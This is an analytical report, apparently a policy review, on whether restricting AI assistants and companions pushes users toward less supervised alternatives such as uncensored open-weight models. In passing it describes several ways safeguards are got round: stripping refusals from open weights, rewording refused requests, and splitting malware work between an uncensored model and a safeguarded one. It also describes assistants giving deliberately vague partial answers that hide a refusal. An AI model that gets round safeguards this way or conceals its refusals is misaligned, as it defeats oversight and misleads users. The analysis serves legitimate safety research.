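To study how users reacted, Yuan and colleagues searched the Chinese social app RedNote. Their searches covered 10 April to 10 August and found 4,035 posts with images, of which an AI model classified 1,556 as relevant. They randomly selected 120 of these, ensuring a mix of lengths and of posts from before, during and after the July deadline. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 posts had disappeared, so they read the remaining 89, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

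People described four main responses, which often overlapped:

- **Keeping the original.** Some saved the old account and its data in case the provider restored the companion.
- **Migrating.** Others moved character descriptions, conversations, pictures and voice recordings to another service.
- **Rebuilding.** Some tried to recreate the companion with their own software or a model on their own computer.
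- **Stopping or starting again.** Others cancelled subscriptions, said goodbye, or took up with a new character without trying to recreate the old one.

Displacement is hard to measure because users can talk to their companion on a new service while keeping their account on the old one. One commenter advised others to try a transfer but keep the original, because access might return.

Doubao's notice directed people who wanted to create new agents to Maoxiang, another ByteDance product. Maoxiang was a supervised alternative because it still had to follow the Chinese rules. But the notice included no promise to transfer existing companions, and some users refused to move. They suspected that ByteDance had closed the free agents to push them towards another product. Some called for a boycott and described people who moved to Maoxiang as "traitors", while others defended those people or objected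 that bad reviews would hurt Maoxiang's own users.

A permitted substitute can therefore fail even when it is convenient and offers much the same feature. Users of AI companions also have to trust the provider not to take the new companion away, whereas the legal alternative to film piracy only had to offer films that people wanted.

One commenter wrote that identity checks or reasonable fees would have been acceptable if existing relationships could continue. This commenter was more willing to accept checks than the British pornography users who rejected them over concerns about their personal data, perhaps because a long relationship is harder to replace than a video. But the commenter was making an argument, and people who accept a check in principle may still abandon it when asked for a passport.

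People who migrated often found that their records were not enough to restore the companion. Some new services stored the imported history but did not use it, and one companion referred to events that had never happened. Another user said the companion's changed manner felt like losing a lover a second time. But one user found that conversation was still natural and that the companion could recall earlier details, and another felt that rebuilding the character and its memories had brought the companion back.

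Disappointing transfers could limit displacement, because some people will give up after one or two attempts. They could also lead people to try more services. One user who was unhappy with a migrated companion began exploring other people's characters while still checking whether the imported one remembered their past.

These discussions are good evidence that the routes exist and of why people choose them, but poor evidence of how common each route is. The search terms included "chat-history export", "AI agent revival" and the names of two companion apps, Xingye and Maoxiang. Such terms are more likely to find people who were trying to save a companion than those who had quietly lost interest. The discussions also leave out people who never post, and some commenters may not have had a companion at all.

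The study's evidence is also weakest on what happened later. Of the 34 posts selected from after the shutdown, 14 had disappeared. Data collection ended less than four weeks after the rules took effect, which is too soon to know whether people stayed with the services they had moved to. It is also unclear from the posts whether people ended up worse off. Many writers were plainly distressed, but the researchers had no measure of their wellbeing before the change or of how they fared afterwards.

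### Rebuilding a companion at home

Running a companion on a personal computer would seem the obvious choice for someone who fears another shutdown, because no company could withdraw the model or change its behaviour, and the user could keep all the records. People who expect restrictions to backfire worry most about this option, because no provider would supervise the conversation.

The Chinese discussions show why rebuilding a companion locally is difficult. When one person recommended it, another replied that they did not have a computer. People who had one still needed suitable equipment and had to set up and maintain the software. One user with a local setup said that it was poor at starting conversations and that reproducing the companion's familiar emotional manner took a lot of work. Another user hoped to keep a companion available by learning technical skills and earning more money.

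Some home-made companions are only partly independent. A user can build a private app and store the memories at home but still send each message to a company's model through an API. The user controls the records and the character's instructions, while the company runs the model. One commenter warned that the companion would stop working if the company withdrew access. Any limits the company applied would also remain, so counting every home-made companion as an escape from supervision would overestimate the problem.

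Technical barriers may only delay this kind of displacement. Someone responded to the person without a computer by suggesting they save the conversations now and rebuild the companion later. A study that ended in August would count that person as having stopped, even if they bought a computer in December and started again.

Users also helped one another by sharing export tools, instructions, prompts and API settings, and some sorted and saved other people's conversations for them. Someone whose assistant refuses an ordinary request usually has no such community. But companion users still have to find the help and be able to follow it, and volunteers can't provide a computer to someone who doesn't have one.

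### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Lee and colleagues interviewed only adults, more than half of them aged 35 to 44, and the RedNote researchers generally could not verify ages. Both studies may therefore provide little evidence about teenagers, who are the main concern of many lawmakers. Teenagers have less money for subscriptions and equipment, and parents may control their devices, but teenagers can still install free apps.

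Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, is the most important case. After the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it banned under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". That shows how strongly some users felt, but not whether they turned to another chatbot.

*Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have cited 2.1 million American accounts whose holders said they were under 18. The figure leaves out teenagers who gave a false age, and one person may have several accounts. It also doesn't show where anyone went, but if a tenth of those accounts belonged to different teenagers who moved to a less safe app, that would be 210,000 people.

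Character.AI's finances are also weak evidence of where its users went. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, but that is not evidence that teenagers left for rivals. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that several families had sued it over children who died by suicide or harmed themselves. Its monthly advertising revenue had risen from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, but computing alone made up 45% of its costs. Revenue can also rise while use falls if a company shows more advertisements.

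Both sides of the debate argue mostly without usage data. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) calls blanket bans ineffective and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. This policy argument rests partly on the record of similar rules for social media.

A researcher could test the claim by comparing Character.AI users just under 18 with users just over 18. The two groups are similar in most ways, but only the younger one lost open-ended chat. Records from their phones before and after the ban would show whether the younger users spent more time on other companion apps, switched to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, or used chatbots less. Ofcom has already tracked younger children's devices in this way to study pornography. The researcher would need to group users by their real ages,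 because teenagers who claimed to be adults may have kept their access.

Researchers may soon have a second opportunity to see where users go. Character.AI is still running, but it has said it will close the platform if it can't find a buyer to keep it going. Rijo gives the deadline for finding one as 17 December 2026. A closure would take the service away from adults as well as from any teenagers who had got round the ban. It would be the closest parallel yet to the shutdown of Parler, and researchers with a panel already recording people's phone use could follow users from the first day.

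## How unsafe are the alternatives, and who uses them?

The least supervised alternative to a restricted assistant is an altered open-weight model run on a home computer, because nobody can monitor it or take it away. These models are free to download and comply with most harmful requests, but nobody has reliably counted their users. Most are much smaller than the leading models. Ordinary open-weight models are far more capable, and their safeguards vary by subject.

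### Four places a user might go

The table lists the places a restricted user might go, ordered from most to least supervised. Crisis support means steps such as showing a helpline number to someone who writes about suicide.

| Destination | Refusals | Monitoring and account bans | Crisis support and age checks | Can anyone withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another large assistant | Mostly kept | Kept | Vary by company | Yes |
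| Open-weight model on a service with safeguards | Vary by model and host | Up to the host | Up to the host or app | Only from that service |
| Hosted service sold as uncensored | Mostly lost | Up to the operator | Up to the operator | Only from that service |
| Altered model at home | Mostly lost | Lost | Lost, unless the user adds them | No |

Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini loses the fewest safeguards, because Google can also refuse requests and close accounts. But Google probably won't know that OpenAI flagged their earlier conversations, so a user who was close to a ban starts with a clean record.

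The safety of a hosted open-weight model depends a lot on the host. Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a service with a filter and on another company's servers without one, and the results differed substantially. The filter may not explain all of the difference, because the model reasoned step by step only on the filtered service.

Operators who advertise an uncensored model choose to do without most refusals. They can still read conversations, close accounts or shut down the service, but they have little commercial reason to intervene when customers pay for the lack of limits.

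When people run a model on their own computers, no operator oversees how they use it. Monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access to the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. Zhipu could not switch off GLM-5.2 for everyone the way Anthropic could with Fable 5. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit, since users get a model that no provider can change or discontinue.

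The least supervised alternative isn't always the most dangerous. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that within this limit, how readily it complies with harmful requests matters most. A small altered model could seriously harm a suicidal teenager if nobody is watching, but someone attacking a company's network would get much more help from a powerful hosted model with weak safeguards.

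### How many altered models are there?

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for text models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (online folders that usually hold one model each), less than 0.5% of the more than two million models on the site. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the total may include models adapted for storytelling without weakening their safeguards.

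New altered models appeared at an accelerating rate, with the strongest growth in the second half of 2024. Growth then seemed to slow in 2025. The jumps tended to follow major releases of ordinary open-weight models, which people then alter. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% of the total before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. The count is more than a year old, and today's total is probably higher.

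Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five originals, on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and ways to evade regulations. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the originals with 19.2%. In an earlier version of the paper, from September 2025, the figures were 74.1% and 18.8%.

The gap is large, but it doesn't precisely measure the effect of alteration, because the test didn't include the originals of most of the altered models. One of the five originals it did include, a small DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of requests. Without it, the originals' average would be about 14%. The effect also varied by subject. Compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% for requests for harmful instructions, and it rose least for requests for biased content.

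Larger altered models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. Alteration didn't seem to break the models, since only about 3% of their responses were errors or nonsense. But the test measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers would have worked, and a model can comply with a request for help with fraud but give useless advice.

### Why downloads do not count users

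The 8,608 repositories had about 43.1 million recorded downloads. That sounds like a huge audience, but a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person. Its download counts can overstate the number of users, because someone who gets a new computer may download the same model again, and a rented cloud machine may fetch a fresh copy each time it starts. The counts can also be too low, because many people can use one downloaded copy.

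Suppose a hobbyist tries ten altered models on each of two computers, for a total of 20 downloads. A developer's rented machine downloads one model every day for a year, adding 365. A website downloads a model once and offers it to 10,000 visitors. That makes 386 downloads and 10,002 users, and 10,000 of those users share the website's one download.

Sokhansanj considers cloud hosting of altered models rare, and found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. Repeat downloads therefore probably distort the count more than cloud hosting does, which would make the real number of users much lower than 43 million. But 837 repositories had no download figures, and people can share copies privately or get them from other sites.

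Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the recorded downloads of altered models, so Hugging Face could make these models harder to find by removing a few accounts. Evidence from piracy suggests this would deter some casual users if other sites did the same, but it wouldn't affect copies already on people's computers.

People who run altered models at home usually settle for much less capable ones. The most common altered model had about 8 billion parameters and needed roughly 16 gigabytes of storage, which a mid-range gaming graphics card can handle. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 300 times as many. People who can afford to rent powerful servers can run much larger altered models.

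### How safe are ordinary open-weight models?

Most use of open-weight models probably involves the unmodified versions, which refuse some requests. Their safeguards seem weakest in cybersecurity. AISI found that refusals barely interfered with its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but usually complied when the testers repeated the request.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found the same weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in simulated settings (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

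The results for biology are more mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology or hacking tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but that it seemed more resistant to manipulation than other Chinese open-weight models. Weidener and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, refused nearly all dangerous biology questions but also most harmless ones. A user who moves to an open-weight model may therefore find it stricter on one subject and looser on another.

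Refusals are also a fragile safeguard once the weights are public, because users can often remove them. Moonshot tried a different method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It took material about cyberattacks out of the training data, so that the model would learn less about them in the first place. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

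| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cut | 90.5% |

The cut removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. It may last longer than a refusal, because removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it the missing material. But DeepSeek's open-weight model was already better at these tasks than the version Moonshot released. One developer's restraint achieves little if users can download a similar model from another, just as one pornography site's age checks sent visitors to its rival.

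### How far behind are they?

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general ability.

| Estimate | Leading open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
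|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Several models, general ability | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since the release of the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate depends partly on its date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

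AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. But two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made a large jump in April 2026 that open-weight models had not yet matched. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5.

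That comparison understates the appeal of open-weight models to someone planning an attack, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. The public versions refuse much of this work, so an attacker without special access is choosing between Kimi K3 and a stronger model that may not help at all.

### What do people use open-weight models for?

In late 2025, people used open-weight models mainly for role-play. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of activity on OpenRouter. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming 15% to 20%.

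Most of this role-play appears not to have been sexual. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens concerned role-playing games, 15.6% were labelled as resources for writers, and 15.4% were labelled as adult content. If open-weight models had the same mix, adult role-play would account for about 8% of their tokens (0.52 × 0.154).

The true share could be higher. An automated program sorted about 0.25% of prompts by subject, reading no more than the first 1,000 characters of each. OpenRouter took the sample from customers who had accepted a discount in return for sharing data, and people who write sexual material may be less willing to do that. The data also leave out models run on home computers.

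Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players choose open-weight models partly for their looser content filters. That is plausible, especially for adult material, but they didn't test it, and several of their other findings suggest that restrictions are not the main reason.

Closed models still handled 42% of role-play tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, so their rules had not driven role-players out. The closed models' share had fallen from about 70% in May, but new open-weight models also arrived in those months and may explain some of the drop. OpenRouter offered almost no uncensored models, so most of the role-play on open-weight models probably took place on ordinary ones.

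Price is a simpler explanation for much of it. Role-play was one of the cheaper uses on OpenRouter, at or below the median of $0.73 per million tokens, and people who talk to a character for hours have good reason to want a cheap model. Across all models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That seems to count against the price explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate price from quality, and cheap models are often worse.

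OpenRouter could use its existing labels to test whether restrictions or price matters more in users' choice of open-weight models. Closed assistants rarely refuse fantasy games, so if restrictions matter more, adult role-play should be much more concentrated on open-weight models than fantasy games are. If price matters more, both uses should be split similarly between open and closed models.

The 52% figure may already be out of date. Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, but 69.1% in one week in mid-2026, according to Tunguz. Growing business use has probably reduced the share of tokens used for role-play.

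### Do malicious users leave mainstream assistants?

Some users stay with restricted assistants. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 as the first large-scale cyber-espionage carried out almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model that Anthropic could not monitor. They may have cared more about the model's ability than about secrecy.

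Threat reports by AI companies will always contain more cases of misuse on their own assistants than cases of people who left for other models. Anthropic can detect a criminal who uses Claude, but not one who has switched to a model running on a home computer. A long list of misuse on mainstream assistants therefore doesn't indicate how much misuse happens elsewhere.

A malicious user can also combine uncensored and mainstream models. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers produced basic malware with an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable model that had safeguards. The mainstream company sees only part of the work, which may look less suspicious than the original request. The demonstration shows that the method is possible, but not that criminals commonly use it.

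Switching to open-weight models has become more practical as they have improved. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

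Attackers probably differ in which models they choose. A state-backed group can afford to run a large open-weight model on its own servers and has strong reasons to hide its work. Someone with little technical skill may try a familiar chatbot and reword the request when it refuses, as many users in Kireyev's data did.

Monitoring, like refusals, can drive people away. A careful criminal may avoid ChatGPT because it keeps records, even if it would have answered the question. A study of refusals would not count such a person, because they never make the request.

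Police could find better evidence on the devices they seize from suspects, which may hold both chatbot histories and downloaded models. The dates in those records would show whether a suspect turned to an uncensored model after a mainstream assistant refused a request, used both all along, or never tried a mainstream assistant.

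## When does a restriction raise total harm?

A restriction can push some people to a less safe service and still reduce total harm if it protects enough of the people who stay. The outcome depends on how many people move and how much more harmful the new service is. None of the evidence on AI users includes all the numbers needed to work this out, but a simple calculation shows which ones matter most.

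### The break-even point

Take the people who were doing something that a new rule restricts. Before the rule, the activity causes an average harm of h₀ per person, to them or to others. Afterwards a share q stop, a share d move to another service, and the rest stay and accept the limit. The activity then causes no harm for those who stop, h₁ for each person who stays and h₂ for each person who moves. Average harm becomes:

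(1 − q − d)h₁ + dh₂

If the new service is more harmful than the restricted one, total harm falls only when:

d < (h₀ − (1 − q)h₁) ÷ (h₂ − h₁)

In an invented example, h₀ is 1, the rule cuts harm to 0.4 for those who stay, 10% of people stop, and the alternative is five times as harmful as the original service. The break-even share is (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (5 − 0.4), or about 14%. For 1,000 users, who caused 1,000 units of harm before the rule, the totals are:

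| Users who move | Harm from those who stay | Harm from those who move | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 340 | 250 | 590 |
| 100 | 320 | 500 | 820 |
| 139 | 304 | 695 | 999 |
| 200 | 280 | 1,000 | 1,280 |

If the restriction made the original service perfectly safe, h₁ would be 0 and the break-even share would rise to 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The share who stop would no longer matter, because staying would be as safe as stopping. The restriction would still raise total harm if a quarter of users moved.

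The result depends most on how harmful the alternative is. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even share is 40% if the alternative is twice as harmful as the original service, but only 3% if it is 20 times as harmful. People who expect the same number of users to move can therefore still disagree about whether a restriction is wise.

Brown and colleagues' estimates for American pornography laws allow a rough version of this calculation based on real behaviour. For every 50 hours that people used to spend on sites that restricted access, they still spent 30 there, moved 10 to other sites and gave up 10. Assuming the 30 hours were as harmful as before, the laws reduced total harm only if an hour on the other sites was less than twice as harmful as an hour on the sites that restricted access.

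Comparing the people who move with the average user can overstate the harm a restriction adds if the riskiest users are the ones who move. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users each caused 5 units of harm before the restriction, then moved and kept causing 5 each. Each of them causes five times the old average, but the restriction added none of that harm. A researcher therefore needs to know how much harm the people who moved were causing beforehand.

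### Count tasks, not people

Many people who meet a refusal will keep their assistant and add a second one, so only part of their use moves. Suppose someone makes ten restricted requests a month. After the rule, they drop one, accept limited answers to eight, and take one to an uncensored model. A count of people would include this user among those who moved, but only 10% of their requests moved, which is below the 14% break-even share in the example.

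Tasks need to be weighted by the harm they could cause, though. When someone is planning an attack, nearly all the danger may come from a single answer. Harm from dependence on an AI companion may instead build up over months, so hours of use would measure it better than the number of conversations.

People who switch services can also start doing new things, just as Instagram users in China who turned to VPNs went on to visit other blocked sites. A person who installs an uncensored model to finish one violent story may later ask it for things they would never have asked ChatGPT. Any harm from those extra requests should count as part of h₂.

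### Benefits need a separate account

The formula measures only harm, so by its standard the best policy would be to shut down every AI assistant. Lost benefits therefore need to be counted separately. They include useful answers that people never get, time they spend rewording requests, and support they lose when a companion disappears. Subtracting these losses from the harm avoided would give a single figure, but it would not show that the people who lose benefits are often not the ones being protected.

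When AI assistants refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's team used its own copy of the model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. A count of users who switched would include this case as displacement to a less supervised model, but the switch probably caused little harm and preserved most of a benefit that the refusals would otherwise have prevented.

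Running the model privately also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted, self-hosted model ready for work that those models reject.

### Does restriction move risk out of sight?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without "governed alternatives" would likely lead people to use AI through informal channels, make countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and shift demand to providers outside Western regulation. Activity would then move from places that someone can partly audit to places with little oversight.

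Gomes expects a different result if people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. More of the activity would stay where someone could audit it, although people determined to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes prefers allowing open-weight models and building checks into the chips that run them.

The evidence for displacement is mostly indirect:

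- **Chip smuggling.** American authorities broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade export controls, but not what share of buyers do so, or what users do when a chatbot refuses a request.
- **The number of models.** By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free tools let people run small ones at home. The collection would probably have grown without any restrictions, since open models are also cheap and easy to adapt.
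- **Prohibited tools at work.** In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools that the employer had banned. One employee is enough for an organisation to count, and a banned tool may be an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT.

Testing Gomes's argument requires comparing restrictions that came with a supervised alternative to restrictions that did not, and none of this evidence does that. The Gartner figure comes closest, because it concerns people who kept using AI after someone told them not to. But without knowing which employers offered an approved tool, we can't tell whether having one helped.

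Gomes is also writing mainly about limits on open-weight models and chips. If such limits worked, users of a restricted assistant would have fewer alternatives, which could reduce displacement. But the point about visibility applies to both kinds of restriction, because a provider can no longer see what people do once they move to a model on a home computer. That loss of information is a drawback even if they do no more harm than before.

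Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement to less safe alternatives may offset the gain. This claim is reasonable, but Gomes does not establish how much displacement to expect.

### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey asks a more precise question, which is whom a restriction delays. The paper models a developer deciding whether to release the weights of a model that could help both attackers and defenders. If the developer keeps the weights private, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's release. The chance that a group has found one after t years is:

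1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the group's speed of substitution, and its average wait is 1 ÷ λ years. Releasing the weights helps only those who would still be waiting, a share of e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative speeds give these results after one year:

| | Skilled attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of substitution (λ) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Already have a substitute | 61% | 50% |
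| Would gain from release | 39% | 50% |

If the model is equally useful to both groups, release gives more help to whichever group is slower to find substitutes. In the table, the defenders are slower, so keeping the weights private holds back more defenders than attackers. This could easily happen in practice, because a criminal group can buy access through an intermediary or use stolen weights, while a hospital's security team has to stay within the law and may have no suitable hardware.

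The result reverses when defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers. In Commey's example of this case, attackers gain about 3.7 times as much from the model's release as defenders do. Attackers can also gain more even when they find substitutes faster, if the model is far more useful for attack than for defence.

A third group, opportunists, will misuse a model if it is easy to reach but will not look for a substitute, so releasing the weights gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Removable safeguards may therefore still be worth having even though skilled attackers strip them out, because someone acting on impulse may give up. Commey assumes, as an example, that such safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much misuse there is to prevent and how valuable the defensive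 work is.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant's refusals, which delay a skilled attacker little but may stop an opportunist. A restriction can therefore prevent a great deal of casual misuse while doing almost nothing about the most capable attackers, and people who judge it only by those attackers will think it has failed.

Even when attackers find substitutes faster, release is not always the better policy. Commey compared four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, controlled access was best in 18% and open weights with safeguards in 44%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it was in the highest quarter.

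Commey chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32% of cases and open weights with safeguards in 33%. The known gap between open and closed models cannot substitute for the missing speeds either. An open-weight model may match a closed one six months later, but a small organisation could need much longer to get it running, and an attacker might steal the closed model sooner.

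Commey's model supports Gomes's claim that restrictions can disadvantage the wrong people, but it does not support the general conclusion that restrictions backfire. Gomes's argument is strongest for a capability that attackers can already get elsewhere. Restricting it then hinders defenders without making those attackers less capable, so the restriction can be justified only by the casual misuse and irreversible losses it prevents.

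### A weak rule can lower safety even if nobody moves

A rule can also backfire without displacing users. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product together. First, a developer makes a general-purpose model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

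The table uses rules from the paper's own examples and assumes that the companies split the revenue equally:

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after the developer's work | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the finished product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

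Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to bring the total to 0.49, the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to do all the work. The specialist does only what the law requires, so the product ends up slightly less safe than before. With these numbers, a minimum just above 0.375 would lead both companies to respond in the same way and would reduce safety by about a quarter.

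The result requires that the rule bind only the specialist, that the minimum be somewhat below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway, and that both companies receive part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way, and setting suitable minimums for both companies makes the product safer and raises both companies' profits.

Nobody in this model switches to another service, so it provides no evidence about displacement. It does show how h₁ could exceed h₀, which matters for the break-even calculation. If a weak rule raised harm from 1 to 1.2 for those who stayed, and 10% of people stopped, average harm would be 1.08 even if nobody switched.

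Rules for companion apps could have this weakness if they covered the app but not the company whose model it uses. However, Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay more for a safer product. Services that sell uncensored models make money by offering fewer safeguards, so the result should not apply to them.

### When will many people move?

Studies of earlier restrictions suggest six conditions that make large displacement more likely:

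| Condition | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| The alternatives are close substitutes | On phones, daily use of similar sites rose by about nine points for every ten that Parler lost |
| Moving costs little | Some Chinese users could not rebuild an AI companion at home because they had no computer |
| People badly want what they have lost | After Trump's ban, use of alternative platforms rose 12% among heavy readers of right-leaning news, and 4% among heavy readers of slightly right-leaning news |
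| The restriction lasts | Americans who had joined RedNote became much less active there once TikTok returned |
| The restriction covers few services | Blocking one piracy site sent people to others, while blocking 53 increased the use of legal services |
| Users have no supervised alternative that they accept | Film pirates had legal subscriptions to turn to, but some companion users in China refused the replacement a company offered |

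The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The piracy studies offer an imperfect comparison of a narrow restriction with a broad one. The finding about how hard it is to move to an alternative comes from online comments. The last condition, which is central to Gomes's argument, has the least support, because no study in the table compared similar restrictions with and without a supervised alternative.

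The list fits the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 fairly well. Rival models were easy to reach, but customers had a weak motive to move and a supervised alternative, and few seem to have moved to open-weight models because of the withdrawal. The removal of AI companions meets more of the conditions, since users care deeply about them and the loss may be permanent. But a new companion is often a poor substitute for the old one, so the list does not clearly predict how many users will move.

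A restriction risks raising total harm when the closest substitute is much less safe. If the substitute is no more harmful than the original service, displacement can cancel the restriction's benefit but can't make things worse than before, even if many users move. Parler's users, for example, mostly went to sites with similarly loose rules.

### Can a provider keep the users it restricts?

In the example above, total harm rises by 28% if a fifth of users move, but falls by 18% if half of those users stay because the provider offers an acceptable supervised alternative. Providers have tried several designs that might have this effect, but they have published more about how the designs work than about whether users stay.

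#### Partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* comes closest to measuring retention, because it asked people how likely they would be to use the assistant again. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered this rating more than twice as much as a partial answer did. But participants were playing assigned roles and reading prewritten replies to single requests, and people who say they would come back may not do so.

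In one experiment, participants given a harmful motive reacted worse to a refusal than those given a harmless one. If this is true outside the experiment, refusals may be most likely to drive away the people a provider most needs to monitor. The evidence is weak, since people pretending to have bad intentions may behave differently from people who have them.

Partial answers may also mislead users. The researchers defined them as replies that seem cooperative but are deliberately vague and do not say that the assistant is refusing. People may like them partly because they do not realise they have met a restriction. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on help for AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), the company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that a tool should either do the task or tell the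 user it won't. An assistant can avoid this problem by giving the safe part of an answer and saying what it has left out.

#### Fallback to a weaker model

Fable 5 notifies users when it routes a biology question to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic launched it with very broad safeguards because refining them first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This decision gave users in other fields earlier access to the model but left biologists with an older one.

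The design keeps people in the same conversation, under the same company's supervision, but it can be hard to predict when it will trigger a fallback. Anthropic says the checks in a similar system, used for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, cover files, web search results and stored memories as well as the user's own words. A harmless question about a document can therefore trigger a fallback because of something in the document.

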